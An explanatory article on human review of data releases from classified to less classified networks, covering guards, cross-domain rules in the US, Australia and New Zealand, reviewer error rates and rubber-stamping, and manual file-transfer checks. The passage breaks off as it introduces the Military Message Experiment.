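# Human review of classified data releases and the problem of approval by habit

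## Why moving data to a lower classification level needs a human decision

Governments and armed forces keep classified information on separate computer networks, and their staff regularly need to move information to a network with a lower classification. For example, an officer on a Secret network may have written a Secret plan for an exercise, with an unclassified annex listing bus times and meals. The civilian contractor providing the buses and meals can access only an unclassified network. The officer cannot simply email the annex. It must go through a guard, a trusted system between the two networks that inspects each item and passes or stops it. Many guards hold an outgoing file until an authorised person has examined it and approved its release. This step is officially called reliable human review, though "reliable" is a requirement, not a measured result.

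### Levels, clearances and domains

In the United States, *Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) defines the classification levels by the harm that officials could reasonably expect from an unauthorised disclosure: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and exceptionally grave damage for Top Secret. Everything else is unclassified. The order also requires the agency that writes a document to mark which portions are classified, and at what level. This marking allows a Secret plan to have an unclassified annex, although the plan as a whole normally takes the level of its most sensitive part.

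People also have levels, called clearances. *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security* (Landwehr, 1981), a review from the US Naval Research Laboratory, describes a clearance as a sign that investigators have vetted someone and consider them trustworthy with information up to a certain level. To read a document, a person with the right clearance must also need it for a specific job. For some subjects, the authorities formalize this need to know as a compartment with its own clearance, so a document might be marked "Secret, NUCLEAR".

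A full security level therefore consists of a sensitivity level and a set of compartments. One full level ranks at least as high as another only if its sensitivity level is at least as high and its set includes every compartment in the other's. Some levels therefore can't be ranked against each other. "Secret, NUCLEAR" is neither above nor below "Secret, NATO", so a file that moves from one to the other can reach people without the right clearance even though it stays Secret.

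Most organisations give each classification level its own network. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions* (2019) defines the usual terms. A security domain is a system or group of systems that one organisation controls under one security policy. When two domains are connected, the more trusted one, which typically has the higher classification, is the high side and the other is the low side. Some domains have no permanent link, and staff carry data between them on removable media, which for security purposes counts as a brief connection. Where a permanent link exists, the equipment and rules that control it, including guards, are now officially called a cross-domain solution. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *cross domain solution* covers both manual and automatic transfer. A well-designed solution blocks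 everything by default and lets through only what meets a policy fixed in advance.

### The rule against writing down

As far as secrecy goes, data may move up freely, because everyone on the Secret network is also cleared for unclassified material. Malicious software can travel up with the data, so guards inspect that traffic too. Moving data down is restricted. In the 1970s, David Bell and Leonard LaPadula of the research corporation MITRE built a mathematical model of military security, which Landwehr condensed into two rules: no user may read information above their clearance, and no user may lower the classification of information. The second rule is known as "no write down". Lecture slides from Portland State University (2008) give its exact form, which is that if a program can observe one object and alter another at the same time, the second object's level must be at least as high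 as the first's.

Without this rule, as Michigan Tech's *Multilevel Security* explains, a process could read a Top Secret file and copy its contents into an unclassified one, which a user with no clearance could then open. The person running the program might not know. Landwehr compared the computer with the tools of a paper office. A pencil or a safe cannot leak a document unless the person using it cooperates, but a program may contain hidden instructions from its author, and the user sees only the useful part. The rule therefore applies to everything a user's programs do, even if the user means well.

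The rule also blocks harmless text such as the bus timetable. If the officer wrote the annex while the Secret plan was open, the program may not save the annex to an unclassified file, whatever it contains. Bell and LaPadula knew that their rule was stricter than military practice, so they provided for "trusted subjects", which may break it because the system's owners rely on them not to compromise security. Landwehr objected that downgrading and similar operations could happen only through such exceptions, and that the model gave "little guidance" on which processes to trust. He thought the main problem was that the model ruled out many harmless operations, so designers had to choose between a system too rigid to use and one that relied heavily on exceptions. One way to handle these exceptions is to have a person approve releases. The general rule stays in force, and a named person who holds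 a clearance and is legally liable decides when to set it aside.

### System high

The officer's annex is marked "unclassified", but it is hard for the guard to rely on that marking alone because it has been on a classified network. Many such networks have run in what is called system high mode. Under NIST's definition of *system high mode*, every user has a clearance and formal access approval for all the information on the system, and a need to know for some of it. The definition dates from 2015, when the committee that maintains it had already listed the term for deletion, but an organisation that runs one network per classification level still works in much the same way.

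Every user is cleared for everything on the system, so nobody has built or tested it to keep Secret and unclassified material apart. A file marked unclassified may contain a paragraph that someone pasted from a Secret plan. Any faulty or malicious program on the network could also have changed the marking, which is only data. Everything on the system therefore counts as Secret until somebody establishes otherwise. The same principle applies to paper. The National Security Archive's *Cyber Glossary*, which reproduces official US definitions, defines a "safeguarding statement" as a notice on a printout that gives the highest classification the computer was processing at the time. Staff must protect the page at that level until "determination of the true classification by an authorized individual".

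Alternatively, the system can attach a label to every object and protect the label. NIST's *multi-level cross domain solution* refers to this as "trusted security labeling". Such labels would give a guard some basis for allowing or blocking a transfer, but the Australian Cyber Security Centre points out that the owner has to preserve the labels' integrity for the life of the information, which is difficult and expensive.

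If the label is no evidence, only the content is left to check, and a guard can search that. The simplest method is a list of forbidden words, which will catch a codename left in the annex by accident. But someone smuggling data out has practically unlimited ways to hide it inside an innocent-looking file, and according to the Australian guidance, a cross-domain solution can only reduce how much escapes when file types are complex. A human reviewer is no better at seeing hidden data, and probably worse.

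A person can judge what the material means. Landwehr gives the example of a picture of the Statue of Liberty with a caption that reads "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon". The picture and caption could each be unclassified, but the combination might be Top Secret. He called this the aggregation problem. US rules recognise it, and Obama allowed officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items when the combination reveals something that the items do not. A bus timetable could raise the same problem if the number of buses revealed the size of the force. In 1981 Landwehr doubted that a completely general program for removing sensitive content was feasible, though he expected tools for highly formatted data within a few years. He was writing long before language models could interpret a document's meaning, so his doubt does not settle what software can do today. But the decision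 also requires authority, and the rules specify who holds it.

### Downgrading, sanitisation and declassification

People who work with guards often use "downgrading" for three different things that can happen to a file before it leaves the high side. In the narrow sense, downgrading means assigning information to a lower level without changing its content. Under the US order, the word applies only to a move from one classified level to a lower one, such as Secret to Confidential, and a declassification authority must decide on the move. Writers on computer security use the word more loosely to include releasing a file that was treated as Secret only because of the machine it was on.

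Sanitisation changes the content. If the annex names the unit's destination and the destination is Secret, the officer can delete that line and submit what remains. Someone must then judge whether enough has gone, since a reader may be able to work out the destination from the length of the bus journey. (In official glossaries the same word also means erasing a disk so thoroughly that nobody can recover the data, which has nothing to do with release.)

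Declassification removes the information's classification entirely, without changing the text, and applies to every document that contains the information. Obama limited the power to declassify or downgrade information to the official who first classified it, that official's successor, a supervisor of either, and others who hold the authority in writing.

Ideally, none of the three strictly takes place in the officer's case, because the annex was unclassified from the start and the reviewer only confirms that its marking is correct. If the reviewer finds a Secret sentence in it, the officer can remove the sentence or ask a declassification authority to rule on it. A reviewer without that authority does not declassify the sentence by letting it through.

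### Counting the errors

A reviewer can make two kinds of error. A false release means approving an item that the reviewer should have stopped, and a false hold means stopping an item that could safely have been released. A false hold is easier to correct. If a reviewer wrongly holds an officer's timetable, the officer loses an afternoon and submits it again, but nobody can recall a Secret paragraph from an unclassified network, even though it remains classified under the US order after the leak.

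Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 files, of which 10 contain something that must not be released. The prevalence, which is the share of files a reviewer should stop, is then 1%. The table compares an imaginary reviewer who examines every file and is fairly good at it with one who approves everything.

| | Examines each file | Approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Safe files approved | 970 | 990 |
| Safe files stopped (false holds) | 20 | 0 |
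| Violations stopped | 8 | 0 |
| Violations approved (false releases) | 2 | 10 |
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 100% |
| Correct decisions | 97.8% | 99% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 100% |

The approval rate is the share of all 1,000 submitted files that the reviewer approves. The miss rate is the share of the 10 violations that the reviewer approves. The reviewer who approves everything is right 99% of the time but misses every violation. The careful reviewer makes fewer correct decisions overall, because the 20 false holds outnumber the 8 violations caught.

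Suppose a fraction p of files contain violations, and a reviewer misses a fraction m of those and mistakenly holds a fraction h of the safe files. The share of correct decisions is then 1 − pm − (1 − p)h. For a reviewer who approves everything, m is 1 and h is 0, so the share is 1 − p, which rises as violations become rarer. If one file in 1,000 contains a violation, this reviewer is right 99.9% of the time.

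The approval rate is also a poor measure of how well a reviewer catches violations. A perfect reviewer would stop only the 10 violations among these 1,000 files and approve 99%. A reviewer who stopped 10 files at random would also approve 99%, but would catch only 0.1 violations on average. Nobody could distinguish the two from a log of approvals and refusals, because a false release is recorded as an ordinary approval. To measure the miss rate, somebody has to know which files were violations.

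When a system treats everything on it as Secret, improper requests are likely to be a small share of the requests to downgrade data. ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that ran in the Pentagon, gave each new file the highest level of any file the user had opened since logging in, so a lunch menu written after opening a Secret plan would be classified Secret. Landwehr argued that such routine overclassification would probably lead to routine downgrading, and that an error or a deliberate violation would be harder to notice among so many harmless requests. He had no data on reviewers to support this argument.

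The extreme case is rubber-stamping, which means approving something without an examination that could have led to refusal. People who approve the actions of AI agents at a prompt can do this as easily as release reviewers can. Whether an approval is a rubber stamp depends on the examination, not the outcome. A reviewer who reads 1,000 clean files closely can approve them all without rubber-stamping any. Approving the same files unread would be rubber-stamping, even though every approval would be correct.

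## How a guard routes a release to a human reviewer

When the officer submits the annex of bus times and meals, the reviewer's decision is one of several steps. The guard has to identify the officer, run its own checks, hold the file, show it to the reviewer, and then make sure that the file it sends is the one the reviewer approved. Guards arrange these steps in different ways, but official requirements in the United States, Australia and New Zealand show fairly clearly what the steps are.

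### From request to log

The officer first chooses the file and its destination network, and the guard confirms that the officer has permission to use it. In its catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, NIST asks for both ends of a transfer to be uniquely identified, so that investigators can trace a violation to an organisation or a person. Without this step, any program on the Secret network could submit files, and the reviewer would have nobody to ask about a doubtful line. The reviewer also needs to know the destination. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Data transfers* (2026), part of the Australian government's security manual, material marked as releasable to certain countries may be suitable for some foreign systems but not others.

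Software filters then inspect the file. Some check its structure, such as its length and whether its type matches its name. Others search the content for forbidden words or hidden data. If the file fails, NIST lets the organisation choose whether the guard blocks it, quarantines it, or removes or modifies the offending part. Encrypted attachments usually have to be decrypted or blocked, because neither a filter nor a reviewer can read them. Without filters, the reviewer would have to spot every disguised or malformed file by eye.

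A file that needs a human decision waits in a queue. Under a US Defense Department requirement, whose text appears in STIG Viewer's *The ALG that is part of a CDS must enforce the use* (2025), the system must have an answer from an authorised reviewer before it does anything with the data. (An ALG, or application layer gateway, is a device that inspects the content passing through it, and a CDS is a cross-domain solution.) The guard therefore can't release a file just because nobody rejected it within an hour. Otherwise, files could go out unreviewed whenever the reviewer was away.

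Under the same requirement, the system must show the reviewer the data in its "native form", meaning as the program that created it would display it. A reviewer who saw only the words extracted from a spreadsheet could release a chart on the second sheet without seeing it. But ordinary programs also hide some content, such as hidden columns, so the Australian Signals Directorate's guide to cross-domain solutions (2019) calls for a manual process that reveals hidden content to a reviewer who knows the subject.

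The reviewer then chooses a response. The US text gives rejecting, forwarding and replying as examples, and it forbids the system to let a reviewer bypass any further filters. A release therefore needs the reviewer's approval but must also pass those filters. Without that restriction, one careless or bribed reviewer could pass anything. A reviewer can still decide what happens to data that a filter has flagged. Under the Australian manual, for instance, data that fails a check during a manual export stays in quarantine until someone reviews it and approves or refuses its release.

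### Tying the approval to the file

Suppose the reviewer approves the annex at 10:00, and at 10:05 one of the officer's colleagues adds the unit's destination, which is Secret, to the same file. If the guard has recorded only that "annex.docx" is approved, it will send the new version, even though the reviewer did the job properly. The risk is greater when the reviewer approves the file on the source network instead of inside the guard, an arrangement the Australian guide allows for, because people and programs on that network may still have access to the file.

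One solution is for the guard to copy the file at the start, show the reviewer that copy and send only that copy. Another is a digital signature. The reviewer's software computes a hash, a short number that depends on every bit of the file, and signs it with a secret key that only the reviewer controls. Before sending a file, the guard computes its hash and checks the signature against it. If the file differs from the reviewed one by even one character, the hashes differ and the guard doesn't send it. The signature should also cover the destination, or someone could send a file approved for an allied Secret network to an unclassified one.

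The order of the steps matters because many guards rewrite files to remove hidden material, and rewriting a file after the reviewer has signed it breaks the signature. The guard can rewrite the file first and show the reviewer the result, or it can verify the signature and then rewrite the file, in which case the reviewer has not seen exactly what leaves. NIST asks for an "orchestration engine", software that keeps the manual and automatic steps in the correct order and confirms that the filters finished without errors. In one possible sequence, described in a patent claim on USPTO.report, the file's owner approves it, a member of a group approves it, and the system signs the file, marks it releasable, checks that it is releasable, copies it to portable storage and transfers it.

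A signature shows which key approved which bits, but not whether the reviewer read the file carefully. A malicious program on the reviewer's computer could also display the annex while passing a different file to be signed, so the software that displays and signs files has to be as trustworthy as the guard.

### Sending and recording

Once the checks are complete, the guard sends the file. NIST wants the component that does this to be very simple, with no filtering of its own, and to move only content that has already passed. Without this step, a file that had failed a filter might still reach the low side through another part of the system. New Zealand's Government Communications Security Bureau (GCSB) adds a physical safeguard. Its *Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)* (2025) requires separate equipment for upward and downward traffic between classified networks and less classified ones. Each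 path must also have a diode, a device that lets data through in only one direction.

Staff who carry a file across on removable media must perform the guard's steps themselves. The Department of Defense's *Cross Domain (CD) Policy* (2015) restricts such transfers to designated personnel. The official who approves the use of removable media may delegate that power only to someone with the rank of colonel or its equivalent. For Secret and Top Secret systems, the Australian manual requires staff to validate the signature and search all text for keywords before a manual export.

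The last step is the log entry, which in Australia should ideally state who authorised the transfer, what data moved, from where and to where, when, why and how. Without the first two items, nobody investigating a leak could find the approval or the approver. Staff must verify the logs of Secret and Top Secret systems in full at least once a month, and those of other systems in part. They look for abuse of transfer privileges and unusual patterns of use. An honest mistake by a reviewer will probably escape this check, because it looks like any other approval in the log. Landwehr (1981), in *Best Available Technologies (BATs) for Computer Security*, observed that audit trails were usually "too voluminous (and boring)" for a person to check reasonably well.

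### The operators of the first guards

Landwehr's survey also describes several of the earliest guards, and in some of these the person did more than approve or refuse releases. ACCAT Guard connected two databases or networks at different levels. Users on the low side could send queries to the high side, and operators monitored the queries and edited the replies to sanitise them. It could have several operators, while LSI Guard, an attempt to provide the same functions on a small computer, allowed only one.

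FORSCOM Guard, which the US Army was testing in 1981, stood between several terminals and one host computer in the military's worldwide command and control system. A single operator screened the traffic for all the terminals. The guard's programs contained much information about what users were likely to be doing on the host, which made its automatic filtering more accurate. It performed well enough for the Army to use in a test, although some users complained.

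Landwehr gives no figures for messages per hour or for errors, so the operator's load is unknown. But it could grow without any change in staffing, since each new terminal sent more traffic to the same person. Delays would also have been more noticeable than with files, because someone at a terminal waits for every reply, while an officer who submits an annex can do something else until it clears. Designers were already planning guards with no operator, but human review survived into much later products. The Air Force Research Laboratory (2021) lists it among the functions of X-ARBITOR, the successor to its ISSE Guard.

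### Which releases need a person

The US rules let each organisation decide which releases go to a human reviewer. NIST's control on human reviews, AC-4(9), requires an organisation to enforce them for certain information flows under certain conditions, both of which the organisation defines. NIST's explanation of the control says it expects organisations to define filters for every situation in which software can decide. Where software cannot fully decide, a human review "may be employed in lieu of or as a complement to" the filters, and organisations may add reviews anywhere else they think necessary. An organisation could therefore comply by having a person check every outgoing file or only photographs.

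ATO Pathways' *The information system enforces the use of human review* contains a related but narrower US control item, in which a person steps in only when the system cannot make the decision. The Defense Department requirement leaves the same two blanks as NIST. It calls for human review because filters may make errors in both directions in marginal cases. To check compliance, an inspector verifies that the organisation has configured the device to enforce the reviews it has chosen, but does not have to look at any reviewer's decisions.

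An organisation's choice of which files to send to a reviewer makes a large difference to the reviewer's work. In the earlier example, 10 of 1,000 files contain violations. Suppose a filter flags 50 files, including 8 of those 10. If the guard sends only flagged files to a person and releases the rest automatically, the reviewer reads 50 files instead of 1,000, and the prevalence of violations among them is 16% instead of 1%. However, the 2 violations that the filter did not flag are released without review. A reviewer who misses 20% of violations will approve another 1.6 on average, for a total of 3.6 false releases. If the reviewer read all 1,000 files and still missed 20% of violations, there would be 2 false releases on average.

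If the filter flags a fraction f of the violations and the reviewer misses a fraction m of those, the fraction released is 1 − f + fm, which is 36% in the example. Sending everything to the reviewer is safer only if the reviewer misses less than 36% of the violations across all 1,000 files. A reviewer who misses 20% of violations among 50 files may miss more among 1,000.

Australia's manual is stricter about which exports need review but less strict about who reviews them. A "trustworthy source" must review, authorise and digitally sign all data before it leaves a Secret or Top Secret system. That source may be the chief information security officer, a delegate, or a service that the officer has verified and authorised, so approved software could carry out the review.

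New Zealand comes closest to requiring a human decision on every release from a classified network. Designated personnel, called "trusted sources", must authorise all data that leaves a Confidential, Secret or Top Secret domain. Agencies must log every export, keep the list of trusted sources strictly limited, and base it on business needs and a risk assessment. The authority that accredits the system must approve the list. New Zealand also forbids any gateway that lets data flow directly from a Secret network to an unclassified one, so the officer's annex would have to pass through a network in between.

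### One reviewer, two reviewers or the author

Some guards let a site choose how many approvals a release needs. In single review, one authorised person examines the file and decides whether to release it. In dual review, two authorised people must each approve the file before the guard sends it. In self-release, the person who prepared or submitted the file also approves it, without review by anyone else.

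Self-release can satisfy the Department of Defense's definition of reliable human review, which is a check on data moving from high to low by "an individual with knowledge of the subject matter", who confirms that the data meets the security policy. The definition does not require this person to be independent of the author. The officer who wrote the annex may well know better than anyone whether the number of buses gives away the size of the force, but the officer also wants the file to go out, and is likely to reread it with the same assumptions that led to any mistakes in it.

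NIST has a separate control on dividing duties between people, so that nobody can do harm without an accomplice. Each organisation lists the duties to be divided. An organisation that wants to use this control to rule out self-release has to include submitting and approving releases in that list.

Dual review provides that division even if the second reviewer finds few errors that the first missed. It also adds a reason to tie approvals to the file. Both signatures have to match the final version, so if the second reviewer asks for a change after the first has approved, the first has to review the file again.

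Each of these arrangements attaches at least one person's name to the release, and that person can face serious consequences. The Department of Defense states that its policy does not protect anyone from possible criminal prosecution for sending government security information to unauthorised people, even inadvertently. The Australian manual holds users accountable for the transfers they perform. Neither provision divides the blame between an officer who submits a bad file and a reviewer who approves it, or between the two people in a dual review. More senior officials accept some of the risk. In the US system, one official authorises the guard to operate, and a risk committee decides whether data may flow between the two networks. Their acceptance does not protect the individual, and the policy has no exemption for a reviewer whose queue was too long to read.

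### No limit on the reviewer's load

NIST's control, the matching US requirement, and the Australian and New Zealand export rules set no maximum number of files per reviewer and no minimum time per file. They also don't require anyone to measure a reviewer's miss rate, for example by putting files with known violations into the queue. The Defense Department's definition of reliable human review requires knowledge of the subject but sets no standard of accuracy.

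The equipment receives much closer attention than the reviewers. Defense Department policy requires the owner of the information to specify the throughput a data flow needs, but this applies to the connection and does not limit how much one person must read. *Fundamentals of Cross Domain Solutions (CDS)*, a Defense Department briefing (Adam, 2024), lists eight kinds of testing for these systems, covering features, changes, sets of filter rules and the sites where the equipment runs, but mentions no test of reviewers. Adam also notes that the detailed US design requirements, known as Raise the Bar, are available through a government network with restricted access. Those documents, or a site's local procedures, may contain limits that the public rules lack.

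The Australian guide on cross-domain solutions comes closest to addressing the problem. It warns system developers that people are unreliable at finding hidden content without technical help, and can become less reliable as data gets longer or arrives more often. It also recommends that a cross-domain solution monitor traffic volume and act when it passes a set threshold, since unexpected traffic may indicate a misconfigured or compromised system. A site could use a similar threshold to stop files from reaching a reviewer faster than anyone could read them, but the guide does not suggest this.

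## What a reviewer has to check in a single file

The public rules for guards contain little about how a reviewer should examine a file. More detailed instructions exist for private companies with classified US contracts, whose staff carry files off classified systems on disks. The Defense Security Service (DSS), which used to oversee these companies' systems, set out its required procedure in *Trusted Download*, down to individual menu commands. A reviewer at a guard has more help from software but also has to decide whether anything in the file must stay on the high side.

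DSS (2018) already used the procedure's current name, Assured File Transfer. DSS became the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) in 2019. DCSA's *Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency Assessment and Authorization Process Manual* (2020) keeps most of the older steps but requires a second person to be present and recommends automated tools. In *Best Practices for Obtaining & Maintaining an Authorized Information System*, a briefing for contractors' security staff, Neto cites a slightly later version of this manual as the staff's primary guide.

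### Who may review

Under the older procedure, the reviewer had to be a "knowledgeable user", an expert on the data with extensive knowledge of every relevant security classification guide. Each guide states which facts about a particular system, plan or programme are classified, and at what level. The company's security staff also had to train the reviewer in the transfer procedure and its weak points. Reviewers need both kinds of knowledge. A radar expert may not realise that a chart can contain a whole spreadsheet, and a computer specialist who finds the spreadsheet may not know whether its numbers are Secret.

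DCSA now divides the work between two roles. A data transfer agent, whom the company has trained and appointed in writing, carries out the transfer. A subject matter expert, who knows the programme and what is classified about it, is responsible for reviewing the data and removing anything that can't be transferred. On DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form*, a manager promises to have agents move data from classified to unclassified systems "only when absolutely necessary". A security officer certifies that the agent has "demonstrated extensive knowledge" of the guides, but the form doesn't specify how the agent demonstrates it.

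Two authorised people must be in the room throughout any transfer to a lower level. DCSA's *NISP Authorization Office (NAO)*, a page of guidance for contractors, distinguishes this rule from dual review, which requires two approvals. The rule requires the second person to be present but not to read the file.

### A presentation of 30 slides

Suppose an engineer at one of these companies has used a Secret system to make a 30-slide presentation about maintaining a radar, and wants to give it to a supplier whose staff have no clearances. Under the classification guide, the radar's dimensions and power supply are unclassified, but its maximum range is Secret.

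The agent starts with a new disk, since a used one might contain old data, and creates an empty folder so that no other file gets copied by accident. Reviewers convert most files to an approved format before reading them, but presentations are an exception. A slide can have several layers, such as text on top of a picture. Conversion merges them, so a reviewer who then found a Secret label could no longer delete it. The expert therefore reviews the slides in PowerPoint.

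The expert first checks the headers and footers, which PowerPoint stores separately for slides and for printed notes and handouts. The expert then checks the masters, the templates that supply the text and graphics common to many slides. Handouts and notes have their own masters, so the name of a secret test site could be on the handout master and never appear during a slide show. The expert also has to read the speaker's notes, because the engineer may have typed the radar's range under slide 12 as a reminder not to mention it.

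Then the expert selects everything on each slide and ungroups it until PowerPoint can't ungroup it any further, because a diagram that looks like one picture may consist of dozens of shapes. Pressing the tab key outlines each object in turn. If an outline surrounds nothing visible, the object may be white text on a white background or something behind a photograph. The expert must move it, bring it forward or change its colour until it shows, or delete it. The 2020 manual adds that the reviewer should open the data behind any embedded chart. A bar chart of the radar's fuel use, for example, might come from a spreadsheet that also lists detection ranges.

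After this the expert saves the slides in one of five approved formats: plain text, HTML, or the image formats JPEG, BMP and GIF. If the expert chooses JPEG, the supplier gets 30 pictures instead of a presentation. Conversion also removes much of what the expert may have overlooked, because a JPEG of a slide doesn't include the speaker's notes or anything hidden behind the photograph. The expert must then view every converted file in a suitable program. DSS warned that Microsoft's Photo Editor did not display all the images in a GIF that contained several.

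Finally, the agent checks that the file names reveal nothing classified, copies the files to the disk, write-protects it and lists its contents. A command then compares each copy with its original to confirm that the disk holds the files the expert approved. The agent labels the disk with its classification and records the transfer.

Some of the 2020 manual's instructions are out of date. It still directs reviewers to a Draw menu at the bottom left of the screen, which Microsoft removed in 2007, though it warns that menus may differ between versions. It also suggests viewing GIFs in Netscape, a browser discontinued in 2008. The checklist omits some places where text can hide, such as the descriptions that authors attach to pictures for blind readers, so the expert has to remember to check those or rely on the conversion to remove them.

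DCSA calls manual transfers time consuming and labour intensive but does not say how long they take. The figures below are estimates for this imaginary presentation and assume 12 objects per slide.

| Task | Assumption | Estimated minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Check headers, footers, masters and notes | Short notes on most slides | 10 |
| Step through every object | 360 objects, 5 seconds each | 30 |
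| Compare the content with the guide | 1 minute per slide | 30 |
| Look at the converted pictures | 10 seconds each | 5 |
| Prepare the disk, copy, compare, label and record | No problems | 10 |
| Total | | 85 |

Plain text slides might take half as long, and slides full of charts twice as long. Six presentations at 85 minutes each would take longer than an eight-hour day. Someone who clicked through the 30 slides at five seconds each would finish in two and a half minutes.

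### Deciding what is classified

Stepping through the objects is tedious, but the expert can tell when the job is finished. Deciding whether each statement is classified is harder, because the sentences, graphs and photographs in the slides may indirectly reveal facts listed in the guide. Suppose slide 12 reads, "The radar picked up the test aircraft as it crossed the coast." The sentence gives no range, but anyone who knows where the radar stood can measure the distance to the coast on a map. A search for the word "range" would not find the sentence, and an expert who didn't know that the radar's location was public might also pass it.

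Reviewers have to check images as well as text. Under the Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2025), organisations with Secret and Top Secret systems need procedures to keep nationality-restricted data, whether textual or non-textual, from reaching unsuitable foreign systems.

One computer system may also hold several customers' data. In Neto's example, a Secret system supports an Army contract and then takes on an Air Force contract with its own classification guidance. An expert on the Army programme could examine a slide carefully and still miss an Air Force secret. This is probably why the reviewer has to know all the relevant guides, though few people may know several programmes well enough.

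If the guide doesn't settle the matter, the reviewer can hold the file and ask whoever owns the information. The procedure requires the reviewer to assume that unreadable data is classified at the system's level. It has no default for a readable sentence whose classification is unclear, so two competent reviewers could reasonably decide differently.

### Harmless items that are classified together

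The reviewer must also consider aggregation, the problem that Landwehr illustrated with the captioned picture. Suppose slide 4 gives the size of the radar's antenna, slide 11 its transmitter power, and slide 19 its frequency and the weakest echo it can detect. Each figure might be unclassified, but an engineer with all of them can use a textbook formula to estimate how far away the radar will detect an aircraft of a given size. In this example, that distance is Secret.

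A reviewer can't find such cases by checking every combination. If each of the 30 slides makes 10 statements, the 300 statements form 44,850 pairs. The radar example requires four statements together, and there are more than 300 million sets of four. The reviewer has to know the subject well enough to recognise a dangerous combination, which is a strong reason to use an expert instead of a clerk with a checklist.

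DSS defined aggregation by reference to restrictions in the classification guides. This helps if the guides' writers foresaw a combination and warned against it, but they can't foresee every one. The required check also covers only the files on one disk. If the supplier received the antenna's dimensions last month and receives the other figures today, each disk could pass. To catch this, the expert would have to remember the earlier release or look it up, and the procedure requires neither.

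### What the screen does not show

Even an expert who makes every judgement correctly sees only what PowerPoint draws on the screen, and the file may contain bytes that PowerPoint never draws. DSS noted that some programs hide information in their files and do things with them that "even the vendor cannot explain".

Older versions of Microsoft Word had a Fast Save option that added changes to the end of a file and could leave deleted text inside it. A reviewer could see a clean page while a deleted Secret paragraph remained in the file. The procedure therefore requires reviewers to re-save Word documents in an approved format. They must also display hidden text and tracked changes, and check the comments, footnotes and file properties.

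Some data can travel in the disk space just after the end of a file, where a reviewer who opened the file would not see it. Disks reserve space in fixed-size blocks, and the space between the end of a file and the end of its last block is called slack space. With blocks of 4,096 bytes, a 10,000-byte file occupies three blocks and leaves 2,288 bytes of slack, enough for more than 300 words. DSS warned that Windows 95 and some other systems of that period could fill this space with random scraps of classified data from the computer's memory.

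The instructions for Unix computers suggest reviewing text files with a hex editor, a program that displays every byte. This is practical for a short file, but a presentation of 5 million bytes would fill more than 300,000 lines at 16 bytes per line. Current PowerPoint files are also compressed, so most of those lines would be meaningless until someone decompressed the file.

DSS therefore called printing the only "SAFE" method of removing unclassified information from a classified system. A knowledgeable user reads the printout, and staff then scan it into the lower system. This works because the reviewer reads the same pages that are released. A sheet of paper can't contain a deleted paragraph or the spreadsheet behind a chart. A malicious program might still hide a message in tiny changes to the spacing of letters, but an accidental leak of hidden data is very unlikely. Printing doesn't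 prevent errors of judgement, since the sentence about the coast is just as revealing on paper. The recipient also can't edit the slides or recalculate a spreadsheet.

DCSA's 2020 procedures still say that printing eliminates the weaknesses of electronic media, but they no longer call it the only safe method. They recommend an automated review tool in place of a manual checklist. Electronic Design's *Air-Gapped Networks (Part 2)* (2023), an article by an engineer at a data storage company, describes software that looks for white text on white backgrounds, pictures behind pictures and text inside images. An expert in the same field must still review the data afterwards. This division of labour seems sensible, since software can inspect 360 objects without becoming less thorough. However, an expert who trusts the tool will probably not look behind the pictures again.

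### Reading one page in five

A printout was the safest copy to review, but DSS let reviewers read only part of a long one. Its *Process Manual for the Certification and Accreditation of Classified Systems* (2016) required the "comprehensive review" to cover only 20% of a printed product longer than 25 pages. Reviewers had to read all of a 25-page report but only six pages of a 26-page report, and the required sample exceeded 25 pages only when a report was longer than 125 pages. The manual also let users who knew a file well scan the printout quickly to confirm that it was the unclassified file they had been working on.

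Suppose a report has N pages, of which k contain classified information, and the reviewer reads n pages chosen at random. The probability that the reviewer reads none of the classified pages is

P = C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b pages from a. With 100 pages, 20 of them read and one classified, this comes to 80/100, so the reviewer misses the classified page 80% of the time. With five classified pages, the formula gives

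P = 80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96 ≈ 0.32.

If a reviewer reads 20 randomly chosen pages of a 100-page file that contains five classified pages, the first classified page has an 80 in 100 chance of going unread. If it does, 79 of the other 99 pages are also unread, so the second has a 79 in 99 chance, and so on. Multiplying the five chances gives a probability of about 32% that the reviewer misses all five pages. Even with ten classified pages, the chance of missing them all is nearly 10%.

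These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every classified page in the sample. If the report contains one classified page, a reviewer who overlooks 20% of the classified pages they read would miss it 84% of the time. The figures also assume a random sample, but the 20% rule did not specify how to choose the pages. A reviewer who always read the first 20 pages would never find a Secret annex at the back. If the report contains five classified pages, finding one could leave up to four others in it unless the reviewer then reads the whole report.

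Sampling makes more sense for uniform output. The industrial security rules behind the procedure allowed approved sampling to verify "the proper marking of large volumes of output". If a simulation prints 1,000 pages of numbers in the same layout, a mistake in the program may put a classified column on every page, and reading one page would reveal it. But if someone has pasted a single Secret paragraph into a 100-page report, a reviewer would have to read 95 pages to have a 95% chance of finding it.

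The standard DSS procedure required reviewers to read all of an electronic file, "not just random samples". A visible Secret sentence on page 60 does as much harm in a printout as in a file, though files justify a more thorough check because they can also contain hidden data. DCSA's 2020 transfer procedures require a subject matter expert to review printouts comprehensively and contain no 20% allowance.

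## What is known about errors in military and government review

The most direct evidence of what reviewers actually do, as opposed to what the contractors' procedures say a careful reviewer should do, comes from a US military experiment in the late 1970s. Users of a message system had to confirm any operation that could leak information, and most of them confirmed everything. Figures also come from the US Energy Department, which from 1999 re-examined records that other agencies had declassified and found nuclear secrets in them. Neither source gives the miss rate of reviewers at a guard, because the users in the experiment were approving their own actions and the Energy Department's reports do not show how many secrets the original reviewers had caught.

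### The Military Message Experiment

In the late 1960s, slow delivery of urgent messages worsened two crises involving American ships, the Liberty and the Pueblo. Members of Congress investigated the delays, and the Defense Department later tested computerised message handling at the headquarters of the US commander in chief in the Pacific, in Hawaii. *Military Message Experiment Final Report* (Wilson, Goodwin and Bersoff, 1982) describes the trial, which ran from May 1977 to September 1979. The operations staff had 25 terminals and used a program called SIGMA to read, file, write and release messages.

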